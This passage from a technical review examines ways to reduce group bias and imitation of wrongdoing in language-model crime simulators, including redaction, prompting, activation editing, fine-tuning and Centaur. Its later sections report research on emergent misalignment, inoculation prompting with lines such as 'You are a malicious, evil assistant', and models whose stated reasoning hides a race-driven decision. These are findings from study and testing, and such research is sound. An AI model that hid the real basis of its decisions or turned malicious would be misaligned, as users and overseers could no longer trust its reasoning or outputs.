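| After removing everything bc2 targets | 62.7% |
| Only county demographics, alleged offence and basic features of the report | 52.9% |

The law leaves a lot of information about race in the report. Compared with the last row, bc2 removes 43.1% of that information, which suggests that locations and physical descriptions are important proxies for race. The test assumes perfect redaction, since the researchers withheld whole categories of clue from the statistical models instead of giving them bc2's output. Walia and colleagues also chose to keep quotations in dialect because a prosecutor may need a witness's exact words. Anyone building a simulator whose agents talk to each other would also have to decide whether to keep dialect.

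It is still unclear whether hiding race makes charging fairer. In *Blind Justice*, Chohlas-Wood, Nudell and colleagues (2021) introduced an earlier program in one large American county and found no substantial change in charging rates. But they had found little sign of unequal treatment there beforehand, so the program had little to correct. Chohlas-Wood, Goel and Nyarko (2023) registered a larger randomised trial to compare about 49,000 cases with and without redaction. They designed it mainly to test whether redaction narrows the gap in charging rates between Black or Hispanic people and everyone else. Walia and colleagues report that the trial has ended but give no results.

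They also raise the possibility that where most arrested people belong to one racial group, prosecutors assume that every suspect whose race is redacted does too. A language model could do the same with a simulated offender whose race is not given.

Removing attributes is a particular problem for research on disparities. A researcher can withhold an attribute such as race from the model and still use the simulation's records to count arrests by group. But that simulation couldn't show what happens when guards watch Romanian customers more closely, because the simulated guards wouldn't know who was Romanian. Hiding race can also prevent people from correcting for earlier unfairness. Tambornino's *Justice without Sight* discusses a study of 336,000 cases in North Carolina in which some prosecutors who could see a defendant's race used their discretion to offset racial disparities in criminal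 records.

### Telling the model not to discriminate

A warning leaves race in the profile and tells the model to ignore it. *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin, Askell and colleagues, 2023) tested this on Claude 2.0, now a very old model. The study used 70 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan or grant parole, and varied the person's age, race and gender to produce 9,450 prompts. "Yes" was always the better outcome for the person.

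Without a warning, Claude 2.0 was more likely to answer yes for women, non-binary people and people who weren't white than for a 60-year-old white man, and less likely to for people over 60. In one warning, the researchers told the model that the law forbids considering protected characteristics. In another, they said that a technical quirk had forced the user to include the full profile, and asked the model to decide as if those characteristics had been redacted. Either warning reduced the average difference to about 0.15 in log-odds, enough to change a 50% chance of a yes to about 54%.

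A model could treat groups equally by giving everyone the same answer, so Tamkin and colleagues compared its decisions with and without the warnings. The correlation was about 0.92, which shows that the model still distinguished between cases. But if a warning halved every simulated offender's chance of stealing, the correlation would still be perfect, so a researcher who adds one to a crime simulator should check the total amount of crime as well as the gap between groups.

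Emotional wording in the prompt tended to increase the discrimination, while a formal bulleted list reduced it. A plain list of facts about Dan may therefore be safer than a dramatic account of his bad day.

These warnings can fail when the prompt is more realistic. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had models screen job applicants whose names suggested their race and gender. They used four different warnings and averaged the results. With a simple prompt, the models showed almost no racial gap. When the researchers added a real company's name, its location and a description of its culture, the gap in interview rates in Mistral Small 24B grew from 2 to 11 percentage points, in favour of Black applicants. Three commercial models developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Whenever a bias appeared, it favoured Black over white applicants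 and women over men, even after they removed the language about diversity from the company description.

Asking the commercial models to reason before answering eliminated the racial gap, but the gap returned when the prompt said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. A crime simulator could have the same problem. A researcher whose agents steal too often might add a similar restriction by telling the model that very few people offend. This could correct the total number of thefts but bring back a gap between groups, even if an earlier audit had found none.

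### Editing the model's internal representations

Karvonen and Marks also tried removing race and gender from the calculation itself. For each layer of the model, they averaged the activations (the numbers that represent the text there) from prompts about Black people and from prompts about white people. The difference between the averages, after rescaling, gave them a direction $u$ associated with race. They did the same for gender. As the model processed a new résumé, they replaced each activation $v$ with

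$$v' = v - (v \cdot u - b)\,u$$

Here $v \cdot u$ measures how far the activation lies along the direction, and $b$ is the midpoint between the two groups' averages. If those averages were 2 and 4, the edit would set every activation to 3 along that direction, whatever the applicant's name, and leave the rest of the activation unchanged.

The edit reduced the gaps in four open models to below 2.5 points in every setting, and usually below 1. It also worked when the only sign of race in the résumé was membership of a university's alumni network, although the researchers had found the direction using explicit descriptions and names. This is an advantage over deleting attributes, because the edit can act on a proxy that nobody thought to remove.

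The edit lowered scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, by between 0.1 and 3.7 points, with the largest loss in the smallest model. It also requires access to the model's internals, which companies don't provide for most commercial systems. Karvonen and Marks cite an earlier attempt by other researchers that removed only about half the bias and worked poorly with new prompts, so success depends on how the edit is done. Their own tests compared only Black applicants with white applicants and men with women. Correcting a simulator that treats Romanians unfairly would require finding a new direction for nationality and checking that removing it didn't also remove useful information about the scene.

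### Reasoning that exposes or hides a stereotype

A model's answer depends partly on any reasoning it writes first. A prediction of high risk becomes more likely if the model writes that young Black men often reoffend, and less likely if it writes that race is irrelevant. An auditor can read either statement. But race can also affect the prediction without appearing in the reasoning, which then makes a biased decision look justified.

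Karvonen and Marks found clear examples of this hidden influence in 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed when they changed the applicant's apparent race or gender. The model's reasoning never mentioned either attribute. Tan and colleagues found that asking for a short explanation before the verdict did not consistently make hiring decisions fairer, and for some models it widened the gaps. Having CrimeMind's model give its reason before its verdict could therefore change its decisions, but it wouldn't guarantee that the stated reasons were the real ones.

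### Several personas in one decision

In *Multi-Persona Thinking for Bias Mitigation in Large Language Models*, Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026) have a model reason from several viewpoints to counter stereotypes. The model answers a question as a member of one group, as a member of a contrasting group and as a neutral member of the public. Each persona then reads all three answers and revises its own. After several rounds, the model drops the personas, reads the final arguments and gives one answer.

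They tested the method on the Bias Benchmark for QA (BBQ), a set of questions about people from different groups. In one example, a grandfather and grandson are trying to book a car, and the question is who was uncomfortable using the phone. The right answer is "unknown" unless an extra sentence says who it was.

The table compares the method with an ordinary prompt and with an instruction to avoid bias. When the answer is unknown, bias is the percentage of answers that follow the stereotype minus the percentage that contradict it. When the text gives the answer, bias is the difference in accuracy between questions whose correct answers fit the stereotype and questions whose correct answers contradict it.

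| Llama 3.1 model and method | Accuracy, answer unknown | Accuracy, answer settled | Bias, answer unknown | Bias, answer settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, ordinary prompt | 60% | 90% | 7.8 | 7.1 |
| 8B, instruction to avoid bias | 62% | 88% | 7.0 | 8.5 |
| 8B, multiple personas | 91% | 88% | 2.8 | 8.8 |
| 70B, ordinary prompt | 92% | 87% | 4.1 | 2.1 |
| 70B, instruction to avoid bias | 90% | 77% | 1.8 | 1.0 |
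| 70B, multiple personas | 99% | 87% | 0.3 | 0.7 |

The method works well in the larger model. In the smaller one, it greatly reduces bias when the text gives too little information to answer the question, but slightly increases bias when the text gives enough. Chen and colleagues emphasise the average of the two, which hides that increase. CrimeMind's main model is about the size of the smaller Llama.

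Predicting whether Dan will steal is not much like answering either kind of question, because more facts about him wouldn't settle the answer and a simulator can't use "unknown" as a decision. A model could do well on BBQ just by answering "unknown" more often, and still give Romanian and British agents different probabilities of theft.

The procedure also requires at least ten replies, because three personas each reply in three rounds before a final judgement. If every decision in a CrimeMind run needed that many, the number of prompts would rise from about 50,000 to half a million.

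### Giving fairer reasoning more weight

Another approach has the model answer a question many times and gives more weight to the answers with less prejudiced reasoning. In *Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness Reward Models*, Hall, Subbiah and colleagues (2025) trained a small second model, called a fairness reward model, to score each step of the reasoning. They trained it on 255,000 steps that GPT-4o-mini had labelled as biased or unbiased. On a sample, GPT-4o-mini's labels matched the researchers' 75% of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other 88% of the time.

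To make a decision, the main model writes 32 chains of reasoning, each ending in an answer. The fairness score $r_k$ of chain $k$ is the average score of its steps, and its weight is

$$w_k = \frac{e^{r_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/\tau}}$$

The final answer is the one with the greatest total weight. The setting $\tau$ controls how much fairness counts. A very large $\tau$ gives every chain nearly the same weight, while a $\tau$ close to zero makes the answer depend almost entirely on the fairest chain.

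Hall and colleagues tested the method on COMPAS, a dataset of American defendants, by having models predict who would reoffend within two years. The gap between Black and white defendants in false positives (people wrongly predicted to reoffend) fell by 25% to 75% without a loss of accuracy. This evidence directly concerns judgements of criminal risk, so it is more relevant to crime simulation than hiring studies are. But the outcomes come from official records, so equal error rates on this dataset don't guarantee equal accuracy about actual offending.

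For one defendant, a reasoning chain that cited the higher reoffending rates of young Black men and predicted high risk scored 0.699 for fairness. Another chain treated race as neutral, predicted low risk and scored 0.931. With $\tau$ at 0.2, the researchers' usual setting, the fairer chain gets about 3.2 times the weight of the other. The chains also disagreed about whether the defendant was 21 or a juvenile, and the fairness scores don't show which was right.

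The weighting may not change the prediction if most chains use the stereotype. If 25 of the 32 resembled the first chain and 7 resembled the second, the fairer chains would have a combined weight of about 22 against 25, and the prediction would still be high risk. If a simulator used the weighted share as a probability instead of taking a vote, the weighting would lower the chance of the high-risk outcome from 78% to 53%.

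Simple majority voting doesn't address bias. It counts every reasoning chain equally, so more samples can remove random variation but not a prejudice that most of the chains share. In one of Hall and colleagues' tests, on moderating comments about religion, majority voting made the gap larger.

The fairness score can also penalise the wrong reasoning. In another case from COMPAS, a chain that mentioned a racial stereotype but based its decision on other facts scored 0.7443, slightly lower than the 0.7450 for a chain that used the stereotype to predict high risk. Race can also influence a decision without appearing in the reasoning, as Karvonen and Marks's 63 résumés show. This problem is harder to fix because a model that scores only the text cannot detect this influence.

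### Profiles based on interviews

A long account of a person's life could make a model rely less on stereotypes. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewed each person for about two hours on subjects including childhood, work and experiences of arrest. Participants also completed surveys, economic games and experiments, then repeated them two weeks later. The current version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5 to simulate each person from different kinds of information.

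| Information in the profile | Survey answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Demographic details | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |

Participants matched their own earlier answers 79.5% of the time. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) still cites the project's original result, that interview-based agents were 85% as accurate as participants repeating their own answers. The current version gives about 87% on that measure. But choosing the most common answer to every question would score about 75%, and agents based on demographic details do hardly any better.

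Park and colleagues also compared how accurately they could simulate different groups. With demographic profiles, the gap between the most and least accurately predicted ideological groups was 7.9 percentage points. Survey answers reduced it to 4.5 points, and surveys combined with interviews reduced it to 5.2. Interviews alone didn't change it significantly, and they widened the gap between racial groups by 1.8 points. The other profiles didn't significantly change the racial gap. Gender gaps were close to zero with every type of profile.

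These gaps in accuracy differ from the gap between groups in a swap test, because a model could be equally accurate for two groups while overestimating theft in one and underestimating it in the other. Another test by Park and colleagues, more relevant to stereotyping, compared the simulated answers with those of the real person and those of an agent given only demographic details. Agents based on a short self-description agreed with the demographic agent 15.6 points more than with the real person. Agents based on interviews and surveys combined agreed more with the real person, by 3.6 points, and also restored some of the variety that flattening removes.

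Richer profiles did not improve predictions of what people did in economic games with real money. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.27 with demographic details and 0.29 with interviews and surveys. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28. This result is discouraging for crime simulators because committing a crime is also a choice with consequences, although the games didn't involve crime.

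Interviews also bring back proxies, since people talk about their neighbourhoods and families and may speak in dialect. Summaries could help with dialect. When Park and colleagues replaced the transcripts with bullet-pointed summaries that removed the original wording, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 68.7%. Shorter interviews might also be enough, because a random fifth of the transcript still gave 67.1%. The researchers paid each participant $60, or about $63,000 in total, but finding a thousand people who have offended and will discuss it honestly would probably be harder than paying them.

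### What happens to direct imitation

These remedies mostly target group bias, and none of the studies measured whether they reduce direct imitation. Deleting Dan's nationality doesn't remove his plan to hide the coffee, and a warning that discrimination is illegal doesn't mention theft. The researcher could add that theft is illegal, but real thieves know that, and a language model may overreact, as one did to the threat of prison in *Law in Silico*.

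More reasoning could increase imitation if the model stays in character, because a longer reply has more room for a plan in Dan's voice. A fairness reward model would probably penalise that plan only if it contained a stereotype. In Multi-Persona Thinking, a model without a persona gives the final answer, but first-person wrongdoing could still appear in the earlier rounds. Interviews with people who have offended might make an agent's motives more realistic but also give the model real methods of theft to repeat.

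Restricting the output is a more direct way to limit imitation. A model that must answer with a single letter, as in *Law in Silico*, can't write a first-person account or give advice on security tags. It also produces no written reasoning for a fairness reward model to score.

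## Fine-tuning on curated data

Fine-tuning aims to change a stereotype in the model's weights, whereas a prompt has to counter it every time the model makes a decision. Zeng and colleagues suggest fine-tuning CrimeMind on data that are both specialised and ethically aligned, but these two requirements conflict when the model has to simulate offenders.

### What training changes

To fine-tune a model, a researcher usually chooses a target behaviour, collects and labels examples of it, trains the model on them, tests it on cases it hasn't seen, and checks whether it has lost other abilities. The target comes first because different targets, such as "steals as often as real people do" and "treats Romanians and Britons alike", need different examples and tests.

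In supervised fine-tuning, each example pairs a prompt $q$ with the response $r$ that the model should learn. Training lowers the loss

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\mathbb{E}\,[\log F'(r \mid q)]$$

where $F'$ is the model in training and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the dataset. This is the pretraining loss again, except that only the response counts, so the model learns how often each outcome occurs in the records.

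Preference training uses two responses to each prompt, a preferred one $r_+$ and a rejected one $r_-$. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common version, the loss is

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{F'(r_+ \mid q)}{F(r_+ \mid q)} - \beta \log \frac{F'(r_- \mid q)}{F(r_- \mid q)}\right)\right]$$

Here $F$ is a fixed copy of the original model, and $\sigma$ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the model shifts probability from the rejected response to the preferred one. A small $\beta$ lets the model move further from the original.

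Researchers often leave the original weights alone and train a small addition to them. In low-rank adaptation, a layer with input $X$ and weight matrix $W$ produces

$$Y = XW + \alpha X L_1 L_2$$

and training changes only $L_1$ and $L_2$, while $\alpha$ sets how much they count. If $W$ has 8,000 rows and 8,000 columns, it contains 64 million numbers. With a rank of 8, $L_1$ and $L_2$ together contain 128,000, or 0.2% as many. The researcher can also remove the addition and rerun the simulation without it.

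### Ethical records and faithful records

The same scene could produce two very different training records.

| | Record for an ethical model | Record for a faithful model |
|---|---|---|
| Situation | Dan is 20, out of work and holding a jar of coffee. The only guard is at the far door. | The same |
| Response to learn | Dan puts the coffee back, because stealing is wrong, and asks a food bank for help. | Dan walks out with the coffee. |
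| Source | A writer who follows a policy | An interview with someone who did this |

A model trained on thousands of records like the first would stop planning thefts in Dan's voice, but it would also stop predicting them, and the simulated city would have almost no crime. Training on records like the second would restore the thefts, but if those records kept the offender's own account of how he got past the guard, the model would also learn to imitate him directly.

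Neither record addresses group bias. To do that, the researcher could copy every record, changing the nationality but not the outcome. If the dataset had equal numbers of Romanian and British records, with theft in 20% of the Romanian ones and 10% of the British ones, the enlarged dataset would have theft in 15% of both. This removes real differences along with prejudice, so it suits a researcher who has already decided that nationality shouldn't affect the decision in identical circumstances.

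Researchers can reduce the conflict between ethics and fidelity by restricting how the data describes crimes while keeping their frequency realistic. For example, a record could end in the single word "steals", with no method or first-person story, and thefts could appear in the data as often as they do in real shops. Researchers would still have to find out how often real thefts occur.

Court files can supply training data, but they cover only offenders who were caught. They overrepresent groups that the police watch, and they can also reverse the relationship between guards and theft. Suppose thieves steal 100 times when the guard is far away and 20 times when the guard is close, and shops catch the thief in 2% of the first cases and 30% of the second. The files then contain 2 thefts with a distant guard and 6 with a nearby one. A model trained on them would associate theft with a nearby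 guard, even though thieves steal five times as often when the guard is far away.

The files also leave out visits in which nobody stole anything, so a model trained on them alone would learn that everyone steals. Interviews can cover those visits and reach people who stole without being caught. But recruiting in prisons yields much the same selection as the courts, and asking for volunteers favors offenders who like to talk.

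### Eighty answers

A very small dataset can change what a model writes about groups of people. In *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, Solaiman and Dennison (2021) of OpenAI fine-tuned a model on 80 questions and answers. They chose eight sensitive categories and wrote a position on each, such as opposing harmful stereotypes. A professional writer then answered the questions in line with those positions. Seventy questions covered broad topics, and ten targeted categories where the model had done badly.

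They trained some versions of GPT-3 on these answers and, as a control, others on 100 passages from books and Wikipedia. For the largest model, training on the control passages made the output less toxic, but training on the 80 answers reduced toxicity further, so good writing alone explains part of the improvement. Human raters also found that the models trained on the answers matched the written positions better, even though 34 of the 40 test questions had no close equivalent in the training set. The largest model stayed within 1% of its original accuracy on 12 of 18 tests of other abilities.

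The training replaced some associations with new ones. When the models completed sentences about Muslims, the largest model's most characteristic word changed from "Brotherhood" to "Heterosexual", and some smaller models still produced "Terrorism" after training. The method worked best in the largest models, so it may help less in a simulator that runs on a small model to save money.

### When the right score is unclear

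Kazi (2024), in *Addressing Stereotypes in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on even less data. One training set had 20 StereoSet examples for each type of bias. In StereoSet, the model chooses between a stereotypical, an anti-stereotypical and an unrelated sentence. Another training set had eight examples for each type from CrowS-Pairs, which has no unrelated option. The table shows how often the model chose the stereotype when the prompt didn't mention stereotypes.

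| Benchmark and attribute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| StereoSet, race | 41% | 24% |
| StereoSet, gender | 48% | 48% |
| CrowS-Pairs, race | 36% | 22% |
| CrowS-Pairs, nationality | 36% | 26% |
| CrowS-Pairs, gender | 21% | 46% |

With two options, a model without a preference would choose the stereotype half the time. By that standard, the result for gender improved greatly and the result for race got worse. Kazi mostly treats the last row as a failure, but also mentions this standard, without settling on a target. A simulator needs a model without a preference, because one that always favours the anti-stereotype would also fail a swap test.

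The gains carried over unevenly from one benchmark to the other. The model trained on CrowS-Pairs chose racial stereotypes only 12% of the time on StereoSet. The model trained on StereoSet chose them 35% or 36% of the time on CrowS-Pairs, depending on the version of the training data. That was about the same rate as GPT-3.5 before fine-tuning.

Islam, Borenstein and colleagues (2025), in *BiasGym*, use fine-tuning to make a bias easier to find. They add a new token to the model's vocabulary to stand for an invented country, then train it on 500 paragraphs that express one stereotype, such as that people from there are always late. Only the numbers that represent the new token change. Next, they look for the attention heads, components that pass information between words, that push the model towards the stereotyped answer. For each head $h$ they calculate

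$$\Delta_h = \text{logit}_h(\text{biased answer}) - \text{logit}_h(\text{unbiased answer})$$

where each term is the head's contribution to the score for that answer. They switch off the heads with the largest differences. In an alternative version, they leave the heads on and add a correction to the model's activations, which is known as steering.

A second language model rated the stereotypes in the output from 0 to 3. Llama 3.1 8B scored 1.49 originally, 0.83 with a prompt warning it against stereotypes, and 0.57 with the same kind of prompt plus steering. The prompt alone accounted for about 70% of the total reduction. Steering helped proportionally more with real stereotypes that the researchers hadn't trained on, where the score fell from 0.45 to 0.17 with the prompt and to 0.03 with both. Steering had no measurable effect on a general knowledge test, while switching off attention heads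 lowered some models' scores by a few points.

Islam and colleagues conclude that stereotypes depend on a small set of reusable heads, but one of their controls makes this less certain for Llama 3.1 8B. Without the prompt, switching off 12 heads that only their method had identified reduced the score from 1.49 to 1.14, while switching off 12 heads chosen at random reduced it to 1.22.

### From sentences to decisions

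None of these three studies had a model decide whether someone commits a crime. Solaiman and Dennison mainly scored what models wrote, as did Islam and colleagues, and Kazi scored which sentence a model picked. As with BBQ, the question-answering benchmark, a good score doesn't show that a model gives a Romanian Dan and a British Dan the same probability of theft.

Training can also improve a model's recognition of stereotypes without changing how it uses them. Fine-tuning on StereoSet raised the success rate for race from 82% to 90% when Kazi asked the model directly which sentence was the stereotype. That skill is useful for an auditor, but a model simulating a decision isn't asked to identify stereotypes. To find out whether the training helped, the researcher would have to run a swap test on the simulator's own prompts before and after fine-tuning.

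### Training on people's answers

Other researchers fine-tune models to reproduce human behaviour instead of approved answers. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, collected 2.9 million responses from 400,491 Americans in 210 experiments. Each record contains a person's demographic details, what they saw in the experiment, the question and their answer. The researchers prompt the model to answer exactly as that person would.

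They trained on 170 of the experiments and tested on the other 40. They measured the accuracy of individual predictions, with partial credit for near misses, and the distance between the simulated and real distributions of answers. For a yes-or-no question, this distance is the difference in the share of yes answers, so if the simulated theft rate were 23% and the real rate 16%, the distance would be 0.07.

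| Method | Individual accuracy | Distance from real answers |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform guessing | 61.2% | 0.203 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 72.9% | 0.205 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, asked to reason first | 72.7% | 0.166 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, supervised training | 69.5% | 0.151 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, preference training | 74.0% | 0.181 |
| GPT-4o with examples in the prompt | 73.2% | 0.161 |

The paper's main result is that supervised training reduced the distance between the model's answers and the real distribution by 26%. But the original model was a weak starting point, since its answers were no closer to that distribution than uniform guesses. As with BiasGym, a prompt achieved most of the gain, with nearly three quarters of the gap between the original and fine-tuned versions closed by asking Qwen to reason before answering.

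Individual accuracy fell because matching the spread of a group's answers means sometimes giving a less likely answer for an individual. If 16% of people in Dan's position steal, a model that always says no is right 84% of the time but produces no thefts. A model that says yes at random 16% of the time is right only 73% of the time, but it produces the right number of thefts on average. Fine-tuning also restored variety. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation was 0.192 for people's answers, 0.154 for GPT-4o's and 0.195 for a fine-tuned Llama model's. This counters the lack of variety across the whole population, but doesn't show whether answers within each group are as varied as they should be.

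The largest improvement came from training the model on part of the experiment it was tested on. When Kolluri and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on three quarters of the experimental conditions and tested it on the rest, the distance fell from 0.219 to 0.063. A criminologist who had asked people about thefts with the guard in three positions might therefore get a good estimate for a fourth by fine-tuning the model on those answers. But these are survey answers, and people may not be truthful about whether they would steal.

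### Gaps between groups after training

Kolluri and colleagues report that fine-tuning reduced a measure of demographic bias by 10.6%. The measure is the difference in accuracy between the group whose answers the model simulates best and the group it simulates worst, so it does not show whether decisions are equal across groups.

Their detailed results are also hard to reconcile with that average. The simulation improved for every group, but often more for those it already simulated well. The difference between the best and worst simulated groups grew from 0.021 to 0.025 among Hispanic, white, multiracial and "other" participants, and from 0.123 to 0.157 among income bands. It shrank from 0.021 to 0.017 among supporters of different parties.

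Their preference training can also make a crime simulator exaggerate how a person differs from the general population. Each pair uses one person's answer as the preferred response and a different answer, from a randomly chosen person, as the rejected one, so training rewards the model for whatever distinguishes the first person.

Suppose the original model gives everyone in the invented region a 5% chance of stealing, when the true rates are 6% for Mainlanders and 4% for Islanders. With $\beta$ at 1, the DPO loss is lowest when the model gives the correct rates. With $\beta$ at 0.5, it is lowest at 7.2% for Mainlanders and 3.2% for Islanders. Mainlanders would then steal 2.25 times as often as Islanders, compared with 1.5 times in the training data. The loss for supervised training on the same people would be lowest at the correct rates.

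### Centaur and its critics

An offender agent makes repeated decisions, unlike a survey respondent, who answers once. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on sequences of decisions from 160 psychology experiments, in which about 60,000 people made more than 10 million choices. They used low-rank adaptation, which added 0.15% to the model's parameter count, and called the result Centaur.

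The researchers measured the average negative log-probability that each model assigned to people's actual choices, so lower scores are better. For people outside the training data, Centaur scored 0.44, the original Llama 0.58 and specialised psychological models 0.56. Centaur typically assigned a probability of about 64% to the choice a person made, and Llama about 56%. Centaur also predicted people's choices better than Llama in logical reasoning tasks, which the researchers had deliberately left out of the training data, and it kept its scores on standard tests of ability.

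It is unknown whether Centaur treats groups differently. Binz and colleagues say that their data lack information on individual differences such as age and socioeconomic status, and are heavily skewed towards rich Western countries. A smaller version based on Llama 3.1 8B performed worse on unfamiliar experiments, which matters for crime simulations that need tens of thousands of replies at low cost. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) describes attempts with models as small as 135 million parameters.

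A model can predict a person's next choice well and still be a poor substitute for that person. Suppose a thief visits a shop 100 times, steals on the first 50 visits, and stops when the shop hires a guard. A program that always predicts "the same as last time" gets 98 of the last 99 visits right. If the program instead follows its own previous choices, starting with a theft, it steals on all 100 visits because its rule doesn't take the guard into account.

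*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar weakness in Centaur. In one task, the better of two options became the worse one halfway through. Centaur predicted the choices in the test data better than Llama did, but when it played alone it adapted less, and in some runs it never switched. The test data came from a standard learning model rather than from people, so this result is only indirectly about human behaviour.

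In a second task, which used human data, people explored more when they had more turns left to use what they learned, and Centaur failed to reproduce this. Binz and colleagues had reported similar average scores on the same kind of task, 54.1 for Centaur and 52.8 for people. The findings are compatible because a simulation can match people's average score without exploring the way they do. In a card-sorting test that was not part of its training, Centaur made far more errors than people, many of them because it kept applying an old rule.

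These criticisms are the most relevant to crime simulation, because an offender agent has to respond to its own past and to changes such as a new patrol. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) and *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) object that matching human behaviour doesn't show that a model thinks as people do. That is acceptable in a simulator if the behaviour is right, as Namazova and colleagues acknowledge. The superhuman digit memory and reaction times that critics described to O'Grady (2025), in a news article for *Science*, are harder to excuse. So is the poor grasp of instructions that Liu and Ding (2025) consider a fundamental limitation in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, because a researcher who adds a new guard through the prompt needs the model's behaviour to reflect it.

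Some evidence supports Centaur. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) used it to simulate 25 participants per experiment, checked the resulting theories against ten experiments with real people, and concluded that such theories can generalise to humans. However, none of the training studies described here tested an offender agent, and choosing between two slot machines is very different from committing theft.

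### When bad behaviour spreads

Faithful data about offenders include examples of wrongdoing, and training on these can change how a model behaves on unrelated subjects. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write code with security flaws. The models then gave toxic and harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and one Qwen model. It did not appear after training on secure code or on flawed code that the prompts presented as educational.

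Other kinds of data have the same effect. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. Steering the model towards honesty lowered the rate only to 20–25%. The effect also varies between questions, so a few reassuring replies are weak evidence that a model is safe. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's activations before fine-tuning partly predict which questions will produce bad answers afterwards.

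A model trained on fraudsters' interviews might therefore become deceptive when it plays a shop assistant or answers the researcher's questions. The educational version of the code data suggests a possible way to reduce this risk. If the stated purpose of an example affects what the model learns, a record in which the model plays a criminologist and predicts a theft may do less damage than one in which it plays Dan and commits the theft. These studies did not make that comparison.

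### Asking for the bad behaviour

Inoculation prompting deliberately uses the stated purpose. During training, the researcher adds an instruction that asks for the bad behaviour, such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The instruction can then account for the flawed code in the training data, so training is less likely to make the model malicious in general. The researcher removes the instruction when using the model.

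In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), models trained on insecure code in this way behaved normally by default. But a prompt such as "You are evil" easily brought the misalignment back. Prompts about writing code, including one that asked for secure code, also brought it back to some extent.

*Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes a similar problem in models whose training data led them to identify as Hitler. In tests without a system prompt, training with one inoculation instruction reduced misaligned answers from 11% to 6%, and training with another reduced them to 2%. But some test prompts raised the rate to 13% in models trained with the second instruction. In models trained with the first, even a request to adopt a helpful, honest and harmless character raised the rate significantly.

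The size of the problem depends on the model and the data. When *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) repeated another of these experiments, on a Qwen model trained on obvious lies, only 3 of 721 answers were misaligned. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that prompts bring back more of the bad behaviour when they produce activations similar to those of the inoculation prompt, and that this similarity predicts the effect better than the prompts' wording does.

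An in-character training record already contains something like an inoculation prompt, because "You are Dan, a shoplifter" instructs the model to play a thief. The behaviour should then return when the simulator uses that prompt, as the researcher wants. But if the same model also plays the cashier, the guard and Dan's sister, using prompts in the same format, those characters may start stealing too. A researcher who fine-tunes an offender agent should test the law-abiding characters as carefully as the thieves.

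### Filtering the pretraining text

A developer could instead remove unwanted text before pretraining. In the Pythia experiment, swapping pronouns late in pretraining reduced gender stereotypes, so changing the text can reduce bias. In the invented region, reporters usually mentioned a thief's origin only if the thief was an Islander. A filter could delete the 42 stories that gave an origin, and the remaining 58, which didn't, would no longer link Islanders with theft.

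The same filter might delete the government report with the correct figures. A broader filter that removed all descriptions of theft would leave the model with little basis for predicting when people steal. Automatic filters can also be biased. Solaiman and Dennison cite research in which toxicity scores were more likely to flag African American English. A filter based on such scores could remove text by Black authors and keep other people's writing about Black people, which would make a model's Black characters sound even more like outsiders' imitations.

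Filtering also requires pretraining a model again, which few criminologists could afford. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) instead adds training between pretraining and post-training to tie the unsafe behaviour to an invented word. The link was imprecise. Every test prompt that contained the word increased misalignment, and often even prompts that negated it did so. If an offender agent learned its role this way, telling the model that it was not in the crime simulation might still make it act like a thief.
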